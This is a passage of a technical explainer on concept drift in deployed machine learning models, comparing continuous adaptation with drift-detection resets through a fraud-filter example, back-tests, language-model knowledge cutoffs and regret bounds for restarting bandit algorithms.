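# Updating a deployed model continuously or resetting it when drift is detected: how each works and how each fails

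## Changing data and the ways to respond to it

A machine learning model learns from past examples to make predictions about new ones. If the process that produces the new examples changes, the predictions usually get worse, even though the model hasn't changed. Researchers call this change in the process concept drift, or drift. The people who run a deployed model (one in use) can respond by adjusting it slightly with every new example or batch, which is called continuous adaptation. They can also leave it unchanged until a statistical test detects drift, then discard part or all of what it has learned, which is called detect-and-reset. Many organisations do neither, and retrain on a fixed schedule or not at all.

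Payment fraud is a good running example because it involves almost every difficulty in the subject. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, based on experience at the travel site Booking.com. When a customer tries to pay, the shop collects features such as the amount, the age of the account and the country of the card. It passes them to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, here fraudulent and genuine. A decision system combines the classifier's output with hand-written rules, then lets the payment through, requires more verification, blocks it or sends it to a human investigator. The features are the input, X, and the correct answer, fraud or genuine, is the label, Y. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine which prediction it makes for each input.

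### What changes when data drifts

The formal definition rests on the joint distribution P(X,Y), which assigns a probability to every combination of input and label. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, give the standard formula: drift has occurred between times s and t if

Pₛ(X,Y) ≠ Pₜ(X,Y).

Some researchers also require the new distribution to persist for a while, so that a single bizarre purchase counts as an outlier, not drift.

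The joint distribution splits into two factors, P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X), and it matters which of them has changed. P(X) describes what kinds of payment arrive. If the shop opens in a new country, it will receive more foreign cards and more purchases at night, but a payment with given features may be as likely to be fraudulent as before. This is virtual drift, or covariate shift. P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the input. Suppose that one in a thousand small gift-card purchases from new accounts used to be fraudulent, and that a gang then discovers that such purchases get through. Soon one in twenty is fraudulent, though the purchases look much the same as before. This is real drift, and the relationship the old model learned between inputs and labels no longer holds.

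A change in the overall fraud rate, P(Y), can also change P(Y|X), because by Bayes' rule P(Y|X) = P(X|Y)P(Y)/P(X). If fraud attempts double while the fraudsters' methods stay the same, the right answer for a borderline payment can still flip.

The terminology is confusing. Bayram and colleagues filled a table with competing terms for the same few changes, and even careful authors mix them up. In *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, Khan and Sadaoui (2026) class customers' holiday spending as real drift and fraudsters' new tactics as virtual drift, which seems backwards by their own definitions.

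Virtual drift can hurt a model, since a classifier is reliable only on the kinds of input that its training data covered well, but often it does no harm. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found that 190 of the 428 features in a public fraud dataset of 590,000 transactions had shifted between the earlier and the later part, yet accuracy did not fall consistently. With that many transactions, a statistical test can flag shifts too small to matter, so a change in the inputs is rather weak evidence that the model has got worse.

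Some changes in the data are ones a model should not learn. If a software fault fills the card-country field with blanks, the observed P(X) changes, but the relation between payments and fraud does not. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) calls this data corruption and treats adapting to it as an error. However, a monitor of the model's error rate may show much the same thing for data corruption as for genuine drift.

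### How drift unfolds over time

θ*ₜ denotes the unobserved parameters of the true relation at time t. In abrupt drift, θ* switches from one constant value to another at a single moment. Tax and colleagues associate this pattern with changes to the shop's own platform. When engineers release a new payment page, for example, the data looks different within the hour, unless they first tried the page on a fraction of users, as they often do.

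In incremental drift, the relation changes through intermediate stages, θ*ₜ = θ*ₜ₋₁ + Δₜ. For example, a gang might lower the amount of each fraudulent purchase a little every week. In gradual drift, each example comes from either the old relation or the new one, with no intermediate stages, and the probability of the new one, αₜ, rises from 0 to 1. For example, a gang might try a new trick on a few purchases, then use it more and more in place of the old one as it succeeds.

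In recurring drift, an earlier relation returns. For example, fraudsters occasionally retry old attacks to check whether the filter still catches them, which is a reason to be cautious about deleting what a model learned last year. Seasonal shopping is a more common example, but Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, would not count it because they define drift as unforeseeable. They treat a change that returns every December as part of the relation to be learned. This view is practical, since a model with the date among its features can handle the December change without a separate method for dealing with drift.

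Some drift in fraud data is a reaction to the filter itself. Attackers modify a blocked attack until something works, so Tax and colleagues expect drift nearly all the time. A less obvious source they describe is the shop improving a separate model that screens people at login. A different population of fraudsters then reaches the payment page, and the payment filter's data shifts even though neither customers nor criminals have changed their habits.

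### What feedback comes back

The discussion so far has assumed that the correct labels eventually arrive. Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, measure the delay with verification latency, the time between an input's arrival and its label's. This latency can be close to zero or long, and it is infinite for an input that never receives a label.

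Much of the research on data streams assumes that labels arrive immediately. Read and Žliobaitė argue that in practice this happens only in forecasting, where the outcome becomes known as time passes. In fraud detection, labels are delayed. According to Tax and colleagues, an investigator's verdict takes minutes to days, and a notification from a card issuer takes days to weeks. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives 120 days or more as a common observation window for evaluating fraud models in payment systems. Labels for consumer credit take even longer, 12 to 36 months according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), because the lender has to see whether the borrower repays.

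The delay also differs between classes. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) notes that fraudulent transactions are identified quickly, while a transaction is usually labelled genuine only after a fixed period without a complaint. Fraud is therefore heavily overrepresented among the labels available for last week's transactions, and a model trained on them without correction would overestimate the risk.

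Some systems get labels for only a sample of payments. Investigators look mainly at suspicious payments, so their verdicts come quickly but are unrepresentative. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes training one classifier on the investigators' recent feedback and another on the delayed labels, then taking a weighted combination of the two. To get a representative sample, a shop can set up a control group, a fixed percentage of payments that it always approves, but this means knowingly letting some fraud through. The payments it blocks usually get no label, because nobody confirms whether they were fraudulent.

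Late labels delay detection and updating equally. Sadeghian and colleagues describe two clocks: anything the system computes from inputs alone runs at the present moment t, while anything that needs labels, including accuracy, runs at t − τ, where τ is the label delay. If labels take 30 days and a fraud gang changes its method on 1 March, the first resulting error enters the statistics on 31 March, and the detector still needs enough such errors to rule out chance. A continuously updated model is also 30 days behind, because on 31 March it is learning from the payments of 1 March.

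Without labels, a detector cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) that leaves P(X) the same. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) argues that any statistic computed from the inputs, or from a fixed model's predictions on them, has the same distribution before and after such a change, so the detector raises alarms exactly as often as it did when nothing was wrong. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, and others have built detectors for this setting, but they can only detect drift that leaves some trace in the inputs. Updating the model has the same limitation, because the data contains no information about the new answers.

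### Four responses

For the fraud filter, the basic loops look like this.

- Leave the model alone: predict, and go on to the next payment.
- Retrain on a schedule: predict; store each payment and add its label when that arrives; every week, say, train a new model on the stored data and put it in place of the old one.
- Detect and reset: predict; when a label arrives, work out whether the prediction was wrong and pass the result to a drift detector, a statistical test that compares recent errors or data with earlier ones; if the test crosses its threshold, discard part or all of the model, rebuild it from recent data or load a saved version, and restart the detector.
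- Adapt continuously: predict; store the payment until its label arrives; then move the parameters slightly to reduce the error on that payment, whether or not anything has changed.

Leaving a model unchanged can be reasonable. Read and Žliobaitė think that in many applications drift may be rare, minor or slow enough for a model to last a good while. According to Dasari, industry mostly retrains on a schedule, and Tax and colleagues say that e-commerce companies have the computing power to do so daily. A drift detector is partly a way to avoid that computation. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) measures the computation by the number of models trained: one if the model never changes, one for every batch of data under periodic retraining, and only as many as the detector triggers under drift-triggered retraining.

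The saving depends on the detector being right. A false alarm occurs when nothing relevant to accuracy has changed. A missed detection is harmful drift that raises no alarm within the time allowed. Even a correct alarm comes after some detection delay. Dasari adds a further delay, which diagrams tend to leave out, because the old model keeps serving customers while the new one trains and engineers deploy it.

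Continuous adaptation needs a rule for moving the parameters, and the usual one is gradient descent:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − λ∇E(ŷₜ, yₜ).

Here θₜ is the model's current parameters, ŷₜ its prediction, yₜ the label and E the error. The gradient ∇E measures how fast the error rises as each parameter increases, so subtracting it moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the error. The step size λ, also called the learning rate, sets how far the parameters move.

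To see what the step size λ does, suppose the whole model is a single number θ that estimates the share of payments that are fraudulent. With half the squared error as E, the rule becomes θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + λ(yₜ − θₜ), where yₜ is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise. If the true share suddenly jumps, each update closes on average a fraction λ of the remaining gap. At λ = 0.01, closing about half the gap takes 69 payments. A larger step closes it sooner but makes the estimate fluctuate more from one payment to the next.

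In ordinary training, developers often shrink the step size towards zero so that the parameters settle, but this is a mistake when the data drifts. With λ = 1/t, the toy model is the average of all payments to date, so after a jump at payment 10,000 it needs another 10,000 payments to get halfway to the new value. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (Read, 2018), which compared "detect and reset" with "continuous adaptation" under those names, requires a step size that stays well above zero for continuous adaptation. Surveys often call strategies with a detector "active" or "informed" and those without one "passive" or "blind". The update rule also needs yₜ, so test-time adaptation, which updates a model in use from unlabelled inputs and its own predictions, has to use a substitute for yₜ.

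An operator can use more than one of the four responses. Dasari, for instance, tested each retraining policy with and without small updates after every example.

### What a reset returns to

"Reset" can mean three different operations. A blank start discards the learned parameters and trains again on recent data. It can be limited to part of the model. Read describes a decision tree that runs a detector at each branching point and cuts off only the branch where the data has changed, so that a new branch can grow there. A reset to the original weights loads the copy saved when the model was first deployed. A reset to the last approved version loads the most recent version that passed the organisation's checks. Sadeghian and colleagues base their rollback on this third operation. It discards the newly trained model, restores its predecessor, restarts the detector and then blocks further retraining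 for a time, except in emergencies.

Restoring either saved copy will undo a bad update, such as one that fitted the filter to a field full of blanks, but it will not correct real drift, because both copies learned the relation that has since changed. A blank start removes the old relation, but the model then has to learn the new one from the labelled data that has come in since the change. For fraud, that data contains very few positive examples. In the bank-transfer data that Amekoe and colleagues used, fewer than one transaction in a thousand was fraudulent. At that rate, 50,000 recent transactions would contain fewer than 50 frauds.

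Each response therefore has its own ways of going wrong.

| Failure | In the fraud filter | Where it mainly arises |
|---|---|---|
| Staleness | The unchanged filter keeps passing a new kind of fraud | Leaving the model alone; the gaps between scheduled retrainings |
| Catastrophic forgetting | Training on this month's fraud erases the ability to catch last year's, which then returns | Continuous adaptation |
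| Collapse | The filter learns from its own predictions until it marks nearly every payment genuine | Continuous adaptation without labels |
| False alarm | Holiday shopping sets off the detector although accuracy has not changed | Detect-and-reset |
| Missed detection | Fraud that looks like ordinary shopping raises no alarm in time | Detect-and-reset |
| Useful knowledge thrown away | A blank start deletes what the filter knew about tricks still in use | Detect-and-reset; scheduled resets |

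## Measuring how fast an unchanged model goes stale

Before choosing among these responses, an operator needs to know whether and how quickly the model is losing accuracy. Staleness is the loss of accuracy in an unchanged model as the world becomes less like its training data. Anyone with a few years of dated, labelled records can estimate it in advance.

### How a back-test works

In a back-test, the operator builds the model they would have built on a past date, then checks how it would have performed since. The steps for the fraud filter are as follows.

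1. Choose a start date, say 1 January 2024, and train on the payments before it, using only the labels that had arrived by then.
2. Freeze the model.
3. Score it on January, February and each later month separately.
4. Repeat from other start dates, such as 1 April and 1 July.

The result is a grid with a row for each start date and a column for each month of testing. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, call it a temporal drift matrix. They measure decay as the average score in the period where training ended minus the average score in later periods.

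A single start date isn't enough, because it mixes up the age of the model with the difficulty of the month. December may be hard for any filter, including a new one. The cleanest check is to test an old model and a fresh one on the same data. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, express the comparison as

A(Δ) = average over t of [AUC(t) − AUC(t−Δ)] / [AUC(t) − 0.5].

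Both models are tested on data from year t, but one was trained on data from that year and the other on data from Δ years earlier. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. A(Δ) is therefore the share of the fresh model's above-chance performance that the older model has lost. If the fresh model scores 0.80 and the two-year-old one 0.77, the loss is 0.03/0.30, or 10%.

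The table below shows the percentage of fraud that each of three filters catches while blocking the same share of genuine customers. The figures are invented.

| Months since training | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 90 | 88 | 86 | 84 | 82 | 80 | 78 |
| Sudden drop | 90 | 90 | 89 | 90 | 71 | 70 | 71 |
| Seasonal cycle | 90 | 86 | 80 | 78 | 82 | 87 | 90 |

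The first filter loses a point a month. A team that can accept a four-point loss could retrain it every four months, though continuous adaptation would also suit this filter.

The second filter works well for months and then loses 19 points at once. This pattern favours a detector, because a fixed schedule would mostly retrain the model unnecessarily and then respond late to the drop. Models with other start dates help to explain the drop. If they all fail in September 2024, whatever their age, something changed in the world or in the shop's software. If each fails about nine months after its own training, the cause is more likely to be in the model itself. It might use a feature such as a running customer number, which eventually leaves the range in the training data.

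The third filter recovers without retraining. Retraining it in month 7 on the last few weeks of data would fit it to a season that is about to end. It probably needs a full year of training data and the date as a feature.

### What back-tests have found

The broadest study is *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022). They paired four standard kinds of model (ridge regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) with 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they picked a random start date, trained the model on the preceding year and tested it a random number of days later. Error grew as the model aged in 91% of the 128 pairs, but this figure doesn't measure how much it grew.

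Some models declined gradually, while others failed suddenly after a long period of accuracy. On one weather dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year before its error rose sharply, while ridge regression stayed steady on the same data. Error also followed yearly cycles, even for flight and hospital data with no visible seasons. Training a neural network on three months of weather data instead of twelve made the cycle in its error stronger and the peaks higher.

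Vela and colleagues showed that drift can be hard to see. They deliberately chose datasets without abrupt changes, and an operator watching only the target variable would have had no warning. They also conclude that ageing is separate from drift, which seems to go too far, because a frozen model's expected error would stay the same if P(X,Y) did.

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) built *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of six tasks that trains models on data from before a split date and tests them on data from after it. Accuracy at telling the sex of students in American yearbook photos fell from 98.0% to 79.5%, and accuracy at predicting hospital readmission fell from 73.0% to 61.3%. Accuracy at classifying land use from satellite images fell only 4 points. The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the six drops in the main results average about 11.5 points, or 15% of the starting score. Yao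 and colleagues selected datasets partly because performance fell on them, so the benchmark can't show how common staleness is. Its more useful result may be that none of the training methods they tried, including several meant to make models robust to shifts, consistently beat ordinary training.

Holzinger and Colletti returned to the yearbook photos in 2026 with a full grid of start dates. The best convolutional networks, which build their predictions from small patches of the image, scored about 93% in the period they were trained through and averaged 79% on later years, a loss of almost 14 points. A small, simple network that ignores the layout of the image lost only 7 points, falling from 69% to about 62%. The researchers advise considering the time between retrainings, as well as accuracy at launch, when choosing a model. Slow decay alone is a poor reason to choose one, since the convolutional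 networks lost their lead only at the longest gaps. In sorting research papers by subject, most models lost only about 3 points of AUC.

Xiong and colleagues tested models that predict suicide risk on the records of a large Boston hospital group from 2005 to 2021. By their formula, a model trained on all the data up to a given year lost 5% of its above-chance performance after two years and 12% after eight. A model trained on a single year lost more than 17% after eight. Their method, which optimises for the worst case among plausible mixtures of past and present models, lost under 8%. Part of the decline was sudden, because American hospitals changed their diagnostic codes around 2015. For one of the methods they compared, ending the training data in 2015 instead of 2016 cut the AUC on 2020 patients from 0.850 to 0.833.

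*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) used data on 1.35 million loans. A model trained on loans issued before 2010 and never updated had an average AUC of 0.608 over the next nine years, compared with 0.661 for a model retrained every year on the latest three years of loans.

These are all reconstructions from stored data, but Yao and colleagues cite one model that people kept using. It estimated flu cases from internet searches, did remarkably well in 2008, and by 2013 was predicting double the true incidence.

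### Knowledge cutoffs in language models

A large language model learns from text that ends at some date, called its knowledge cutoff. Developers usually state this date, but the model's knowledge can thin out at a different one, called its effective cutoff.

One way to measure staleness is with perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and looked for the month whose versions each model predicted best. Models trained on a dataset with a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia predicted the March 2020 versions best. The RedPajama models predicted versions from 2019 best, even though their training data included a March 2023 copy. Cheng and colleagues found that new web crawls contain a lot of old text, including old Wikipedia articles copied to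 other sites. Deduplication software misses copies that differ slightly, so the older versions can outnumber the current one in the training data.

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide, but questions about dated events work on any model. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, put 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events to each model and used a changepoint algorithm to find the dates where the average score drops. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the score dropped at September 2023. OpenAI had stated a cutoff of July 2024, and the model gave September 2021 when asked. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, a mild one in February 2023 and a collapse in December 2024, so no single cutoff date describes it well. Refusals complicate the method because developers may train a model to decline questions about events after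 the stated cutoff, even if its training text covered them.

The effective cutoff can also be later than the stated one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) puts the difference at up to a few months and treats the release date as the only strict upper bound. A late cutoff can spoil a back-test, because the training data of a model asked to "predict" May's share prices may already include information about them. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) consider developers' stated dates too inconsistent in scope and definition for comparing models' cutoffs. Instead, they ask 200 multiple-choice questions about each month's financial facts and look for the first month in which accuracy reaches its final low level.

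Even when an update is in the training data, a model may not use it. In July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, and *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the change. At least 20 could usually name the new province when the question mentioned the reform. But when asked about old addresses with no mention of the reform, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Starting the question with "as of" and a recent month raised this to as much as 100%. Putting today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, helped much less. In a test of 12 models without step-by-step reasoning, 10 still gave only the old province at least 68% of the time. Some of what looks like missing knowledge is therefore a tendency to give older answers, which can be corrected by adding a few words to the question.

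Benchmark answer keys also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions in the benchmarks it examined had outdated answers by July 2025. A model that gives the current answer to one of these questions is marked wrong.

### Looking facts up instead of retraining

Retrieval updates the facts available to a language model without changing its parameters. For each question, the system searches the web or a document store and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model answers. Correcting a fact by replacing a document is much quicker than continued pretraining, which trains the model further on new text and risks catastrophic forgetting.

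Outside evidence helps only if the system looks it up. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) report in *How often do Answers Change?* that models struggle to decide when a question needs it. Pęzik and colleagues asked a Llama 3.1 model indirectly whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. Nothing in the question indicated that the answer could change over time. The model relied on outdated, less protective American standards and gave no hint that they might be old, although the level in question was by then the EU's limit.

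The document store can also be stale or hold several versions of a fact. When Phan and Nguyen supplied old and new passages together, small models without knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time. Five models with that knowledge did so 0–5% of the time, though they also differed from the small models in size or developer. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) tested 14 models on text in which facts change repeatedly and found that they were slow to register the changes and easily distracted.

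More fundamentally, retrieval supplies only what somebody has written down. A fraud filter relies on a statistical relation between a payment's features and the chance of fraud, and no document states whether a new payment is genuine. Retrieval could give a language model a description of a known trick, but not of a new one until people have noticed it and written about it. If P(Y|X) has changed in a way that only labelled examples reveal, somebody has to collect the examples and change the model.

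### How label delay limits the response

Suppose labels take τ days to arrive, training, checking and releasing a new model takes d days, and the shop retrains every T days. On the day of a release, the newest labelled payments used to train the model are τ + d days old. Just before the next release they are τ + d + T days old, so their average age between releases is τ + d + T/2.

With τ = 30 and d = 5, monthly retraining gives an average age of 50 days, weekly retraining 38.5 and daily retraining 35.5. The steadily declining filter in the table loses about a point every 30 days, so its average losses are about 1.7, 1.3 and 1.2 points. Going from monthly to weekly retraining recovers 0.4 points, and going from weekly to daily recovers another 0.1. No schedule can get the age below 35 days. An error-based detector needs the same labels, so it can't respond any sooner.

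The limit varies widely between applications. Yao and colleagues predict whether a patient will be readmitted within 15 days, so a hospital could reasonably update their model every month. Xiong and colleagues predict suicide attempts within a year of a visit, so the "fresh" model in their formula, trained on the same year's visits, could not have existed during that year. No retraining schedule could recover some of the loss they measured. Rahman and Tabassum assume that the outcomes of last year's loans are known when they retrain. Since credit labels usually take one to three years to arrive, yearly retraining probably helps less in practice than it does in their results.

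Retraining can't keep up with drift that passes in less than τ + d. If a wave of fraud lasts three weeks, it will be over before any model trained on its 30-day labels goes live, and that model will have learned a pattern that no longer exists. The shop has to rely on hand-written rules or get some labels sooner. If investigators return verdicts on a sample of payments within two days, τ + d falls from 35 days to 7, at least for the kinds of payment they look at.

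## Calculating when tracking beats restarting

Once a back-test has shown how quickly a model loses accuracy, the next step is to find which response loses the least. Most of the trade-off between continuous adaptation (tracking) and resets to a blank start (restarting) appears when estimating a single changing number from noisy readings, a problem simple enough to work out by hand.

### Tracking a steadily moving value

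Let the true value at step t be μₜ, and let each reading be yₜ = μₜ + noise, where the noise averages zero and has variance σ². The tracker uses the update rule from the first section, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + λ(yₜ − θₜ). Meanwhile the true value rises by v at every step. The error eₜ = θₜ − μₜ then follows

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)eₜ + λ × noise − v.

In the long run the average error m satisfies m = (1 − λ)m − v, which gives m = −v/λ. The estimate trails the true value by v/λ. The variance S of the error satisfies S = (1 − λ)²S + λ²σ², which gives S = λσ²/(2 − λ). The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the lag:

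λσ²/(2 − λ) + (v/λ)².

Increasing the step size λ raises the noise term and lowers the lag term. For small λ, the noise term is close to λσ²/2, and the sum of the two terms is lowest at λ = (4v²/σ²)^(1/3). With σ² = 1 and v = 0.001, the best step size is about 0.016. Noise then contributes 0.008 and lag 0.004, for a total of 0.012 per step.

Now suppose that the operator restarts every H steps and takes a plain average of the readings since the last restart. After n readings the average has variance σ²/n, and it trails the true value by (n + 1)v/2. If the old estimate stays in use until the first new reading arrives, the error per step is

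(1/H) × the sum over n = 1 to H of [σ²/n + v²(n + 1)²/4].

For the same noise and drift, the best H is about 317, which gives an error of about 0.028, more than twice the tracker's. The error is larger because the restarted average's memory varies in length, with too few readings early in each cycle and too many old ones at the end. An average that always covers the latest 126 readings has an error of 0.012, the same as the tracker's.

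### Responding to a sudden jump

Suppose instead that the true value jumps by 1 every 10,000 steps and stays constant in between. The table gives the total squared error over 10,000 steps, with σ² = 1.

| Response | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Track with the best constant step size, 0.01 | 100 |
| Restart 20 steps after the jump | 30 |
| Restart when nothing has changed | 10 |
| Miss the jump and keep averaging all readings, old and new | 5,000 |

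Noise adds about 10,000 × λ/2 to the tracker's total squared error. After the jump, its error is multiplied by 1 − λ at each step, so the squared errors add up to about 1/(2λ). At λ = 0.01, each part comes to 50. The restarted average accumulates 20 during the detection delay, when it is wrong by 1 at every step, and then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, or about 10, over the rest of the cycle.

A needless restart also adds this total error of 10. Keeping an average of 10,000 earlier readings would have added only 0.7 over the same period, so the false alarm increases the error by about 9. After a missed jump, the old readings still make up 10,000/(10,000 + n) of the average when n new ones have arrived. The squares of these fractions add up to 5,000 over the same period.

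In this model, a missed jump does as much harm as about 550 false alarms. Restarting still beats tracking with nine evenly spaced false alarms per cycle, or with a detection delay of up to 90 steps, but it loses its advantage if it misses more than about one jump in 70. Late labels hardly affect the comparison because they delay both methods equally.

The size of the jump matters more. For a jump of size J, the best tracker has a total loss of 100J. A standard detector's delay grows roughly as 1/J², but each step of delay adds a loss of J², so the loss from the delay is about the same for any jump. If detection takes 20 steps at J = 1, restarting has a total loss of about 30, including about 20 from the delay. Tracking therefore has the lower loss for jumps smaller than about 0.3, a third of the noise's standard deviation.

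An operator can also combine tracking and restarting. Restarting a plain average, whose step size is 1/n, amounts to raising the step size to 1 and letting it fall again. If the data has both jumps and steady drift, the step size can fall as 1/n after each alarm until it reaches the best value for the drift, then stay there. With v = 0.001, it would reach that value after 63 readings.

Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021) give a more general result in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*. They split the error of gradient descent on a changing problem into three parts: the error left over from a bad starting point, the noise in the gradients, and the drift. They find that when drift is small relative to noise, reducing the step size in stages tracks the moving optimum significantly better. This is consistent with the earlier warning about shrinking step sizes, as long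 as the step size levels off above zero.

### Why large models make restarts dearer

A restarted model has to relearn everything, including whatever hasn't changed. Suppose the model estimates k separate averages instead of one, and the jump has the same total size of 1, spread across them. The restarted model now has to relearn k averages, so its total is about 20 + 10k. The tracker can lower its step size to compensate for the extra noise, so its total grows only to 100√k. The two totals are equal at about k = 100, and the tracker's is lower for larger k.

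This assumes that the change is small compared with what the model has learned. If each of the k averages jumps by 1, both totals grow k-fold and the restart keeps its advantage. For a large model, it is therefore more useful to ask how much of what it learned is now wrong.

A neural network isn't a set of separate averages, and its parameter count is a poor guide to how many examples it needs. But most of what a large network has learned will usually still hold after any one change. A new fraud technique doesn't alter what ordinary shopping looks like, and a language model doesn't have to relearn grammar to learn that Vietnam has merged its provinces. A network restarted from scratch needs a great deal of data and computation to relearn all of this. Restarting one part of the model, or training further from a saved copy, takes less of both because it discards less.

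### What theory guarantees for more general models

Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, asked how fast a classification rule can change before a learner loses track of it. The input distribution is fixed, so only P(Y|X) drifts. At each step the learner predicts the label of a random input and then sees the correct one. An adversary chooses the sequence of rules in advance, but successive rules may differ on at most a small fraction of inputs, called the drift rate.

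Their learner keeps a window of recent examples and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, it needs about d/ε examples to get the error down to ε, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a class of rules can produce. While it collects them, the true rule can change on a fraction of inputs no larger than d/ε times the drift rate. Keeping that fraction below ε requires a drift rate below about ε²/d.

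Halving the error requires drift to be a quarter as fast, and doubling the model's complexity requires it to be half as fast. Helmbold and Long proved that for some common classes, including linear classifiers, no algorithm can tolerate drift faster than a constant times ε²/d, where ε is the error and d is the model's complexity, however much computing power it has. So refitting to a window of the right length is close to the best possible in their setting.

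Later work mostly measures dynamic regret. This is the total extra cost of the learner's choices compared with those of an oracle that knows the best model at every step:

the sum over t = 1 to T of [fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(x*ₜ)].

Here fₜ(x) is the expected loss of model x at step t, xₜ is the learner's model, and x*ₜ is the best model at that step. The totals in the table above are dynamic regrets. Static regret, the older measure, compares the learner with the best single model for the whole period, which can be an easy standard to meet. If the target is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, the best fixed guess is ½. Guessing ½ throughout gives zero static regret, but its dynamic regret under squared error is T/4.

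Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, showed how to turn an algorithm with low static regret into one with low dynamic regret by restarting it every H steps. They measure drift with a variation budget V, the sum of the largest changes in any model's cost from each step to the next. Their bound on the dynamic regret is

(T/H, rounded up) × G(H) + 2HV,

where G(H) is the algorithm's static regret over H steps. The first term is the price of learning afresh in every batch. The second covers drift within batches. If costs change by a total of w during a batch, the model that is best at one step can be at most 2w worse than the best at any other, and this can happen at each of the H steps.

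For gradient descent on convex costs, which have no separate valleys to get stuck in, G(H) grows as √H. The two terms balance when H is about (T/V)^(2/3), giving a regret of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3). Besbes and colleagues proved that no method that learns from noisy gradients of such costs can achieve a better rate. Over a million steps with V = 1, the formula gives a restart every 10,000 steps and a regret of order 10,000, compared with 1,000 if nothing changed. Their method need not start from scratch at each restart, because the first choice in each batch can use information from the previous batch.

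If V grows in proportion to T, no method can bring the average regret down to zero. Steady drift is such a case, and the tracker's error of 0.012 per step never goes away.

An optimal rate is optimal only up to a constant factor, so the theory may seem to favour scheduled restarts more than the worked example does. In the example, the errors of the tracker and the restarted average both shrink as v^(2/3), apart from a logarithm for the latter, but one error is more than twice the other, which an operator would notice. These guarantees also don't directly cover neural networks, whose costs are far from convex.

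### Three ways to forget

Much of the research on restarts concerns bandit problems, in which the learner chooses an action at each step and sees only that action's reward. The fraud filter has a similar problem, since the payments it blocks rarely get a label. In a linear bandit, the expected reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, and drift means the weights change. The path length P is the total distance they move.

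*A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares three ways of forgetting old data: keeping only a window of recent examples, discounting examples as they age, and restarting at fixed intervals. Discounting is the closest of these to continuous adaptation. All three have a regret bound of order T^(3/4)P^(1/4), ignoring logarithms and the number of features, but restarting is the simplest to run. Unlike a window, it doesn't have to store past examples, and in the paper's tests discounting took nearly twice as long to compute as restarting.

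Earlier papers and the 2020 version of this one claimed the better rate T^(2/3)P^(1/3). Zhao and colleagues found that the proofs relied on a matrix quantity never exceeding 1, and they constructed a case in which it grows with the square root of the restart period. Their corrected analysis gives the weaker rate for all three methods.

They also ran simulations of 50,000 steps. Restarts and windows did better than discounting when the weights changed abruptly, but discounting did best when they changed gradually. This agrees with the worked example, although the simulations used artificial data with only two features. They set the restart period to ten times the value in their formula, which shows how much the theory leaves to tuning. Periodic restarts are still in use. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) adds them to a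 linear bandit algorithm that gives less weight to noisier rewards.

### Restarting without knowing the amount of drift

The best restart period depends on V or P, which an operator doesn't know in advance. Zhao and colleagues therefore run a second bandit algorithm that tries out different periods. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) introduces an algorithm called MASTER, which instead restarts when it detects a change. MASTER can wrap around many existing algorithms that work in a stable environment, as long as they produce an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward.

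Drift is hard to detect here because a learner seldom tries actions that did badly in the past, so it may miss the change if one of them becomes the best. To address this, MASTER occasionally starts fresh copies of the base algorithm, which explore from scratch.

1. Divide time into blocks, each twice as long as the last.
2. Divide each block into slots of every length that is a power of two, and start a fresh copy in some slots at random. In a block of 1,024 steps, each 64-step slot gets a copy with a probability of roughly 1/4, and each one-step slot with a probability of roughly 1/32.
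3. At each step, let the copy with the shortest slot choose the action, and pause the others.
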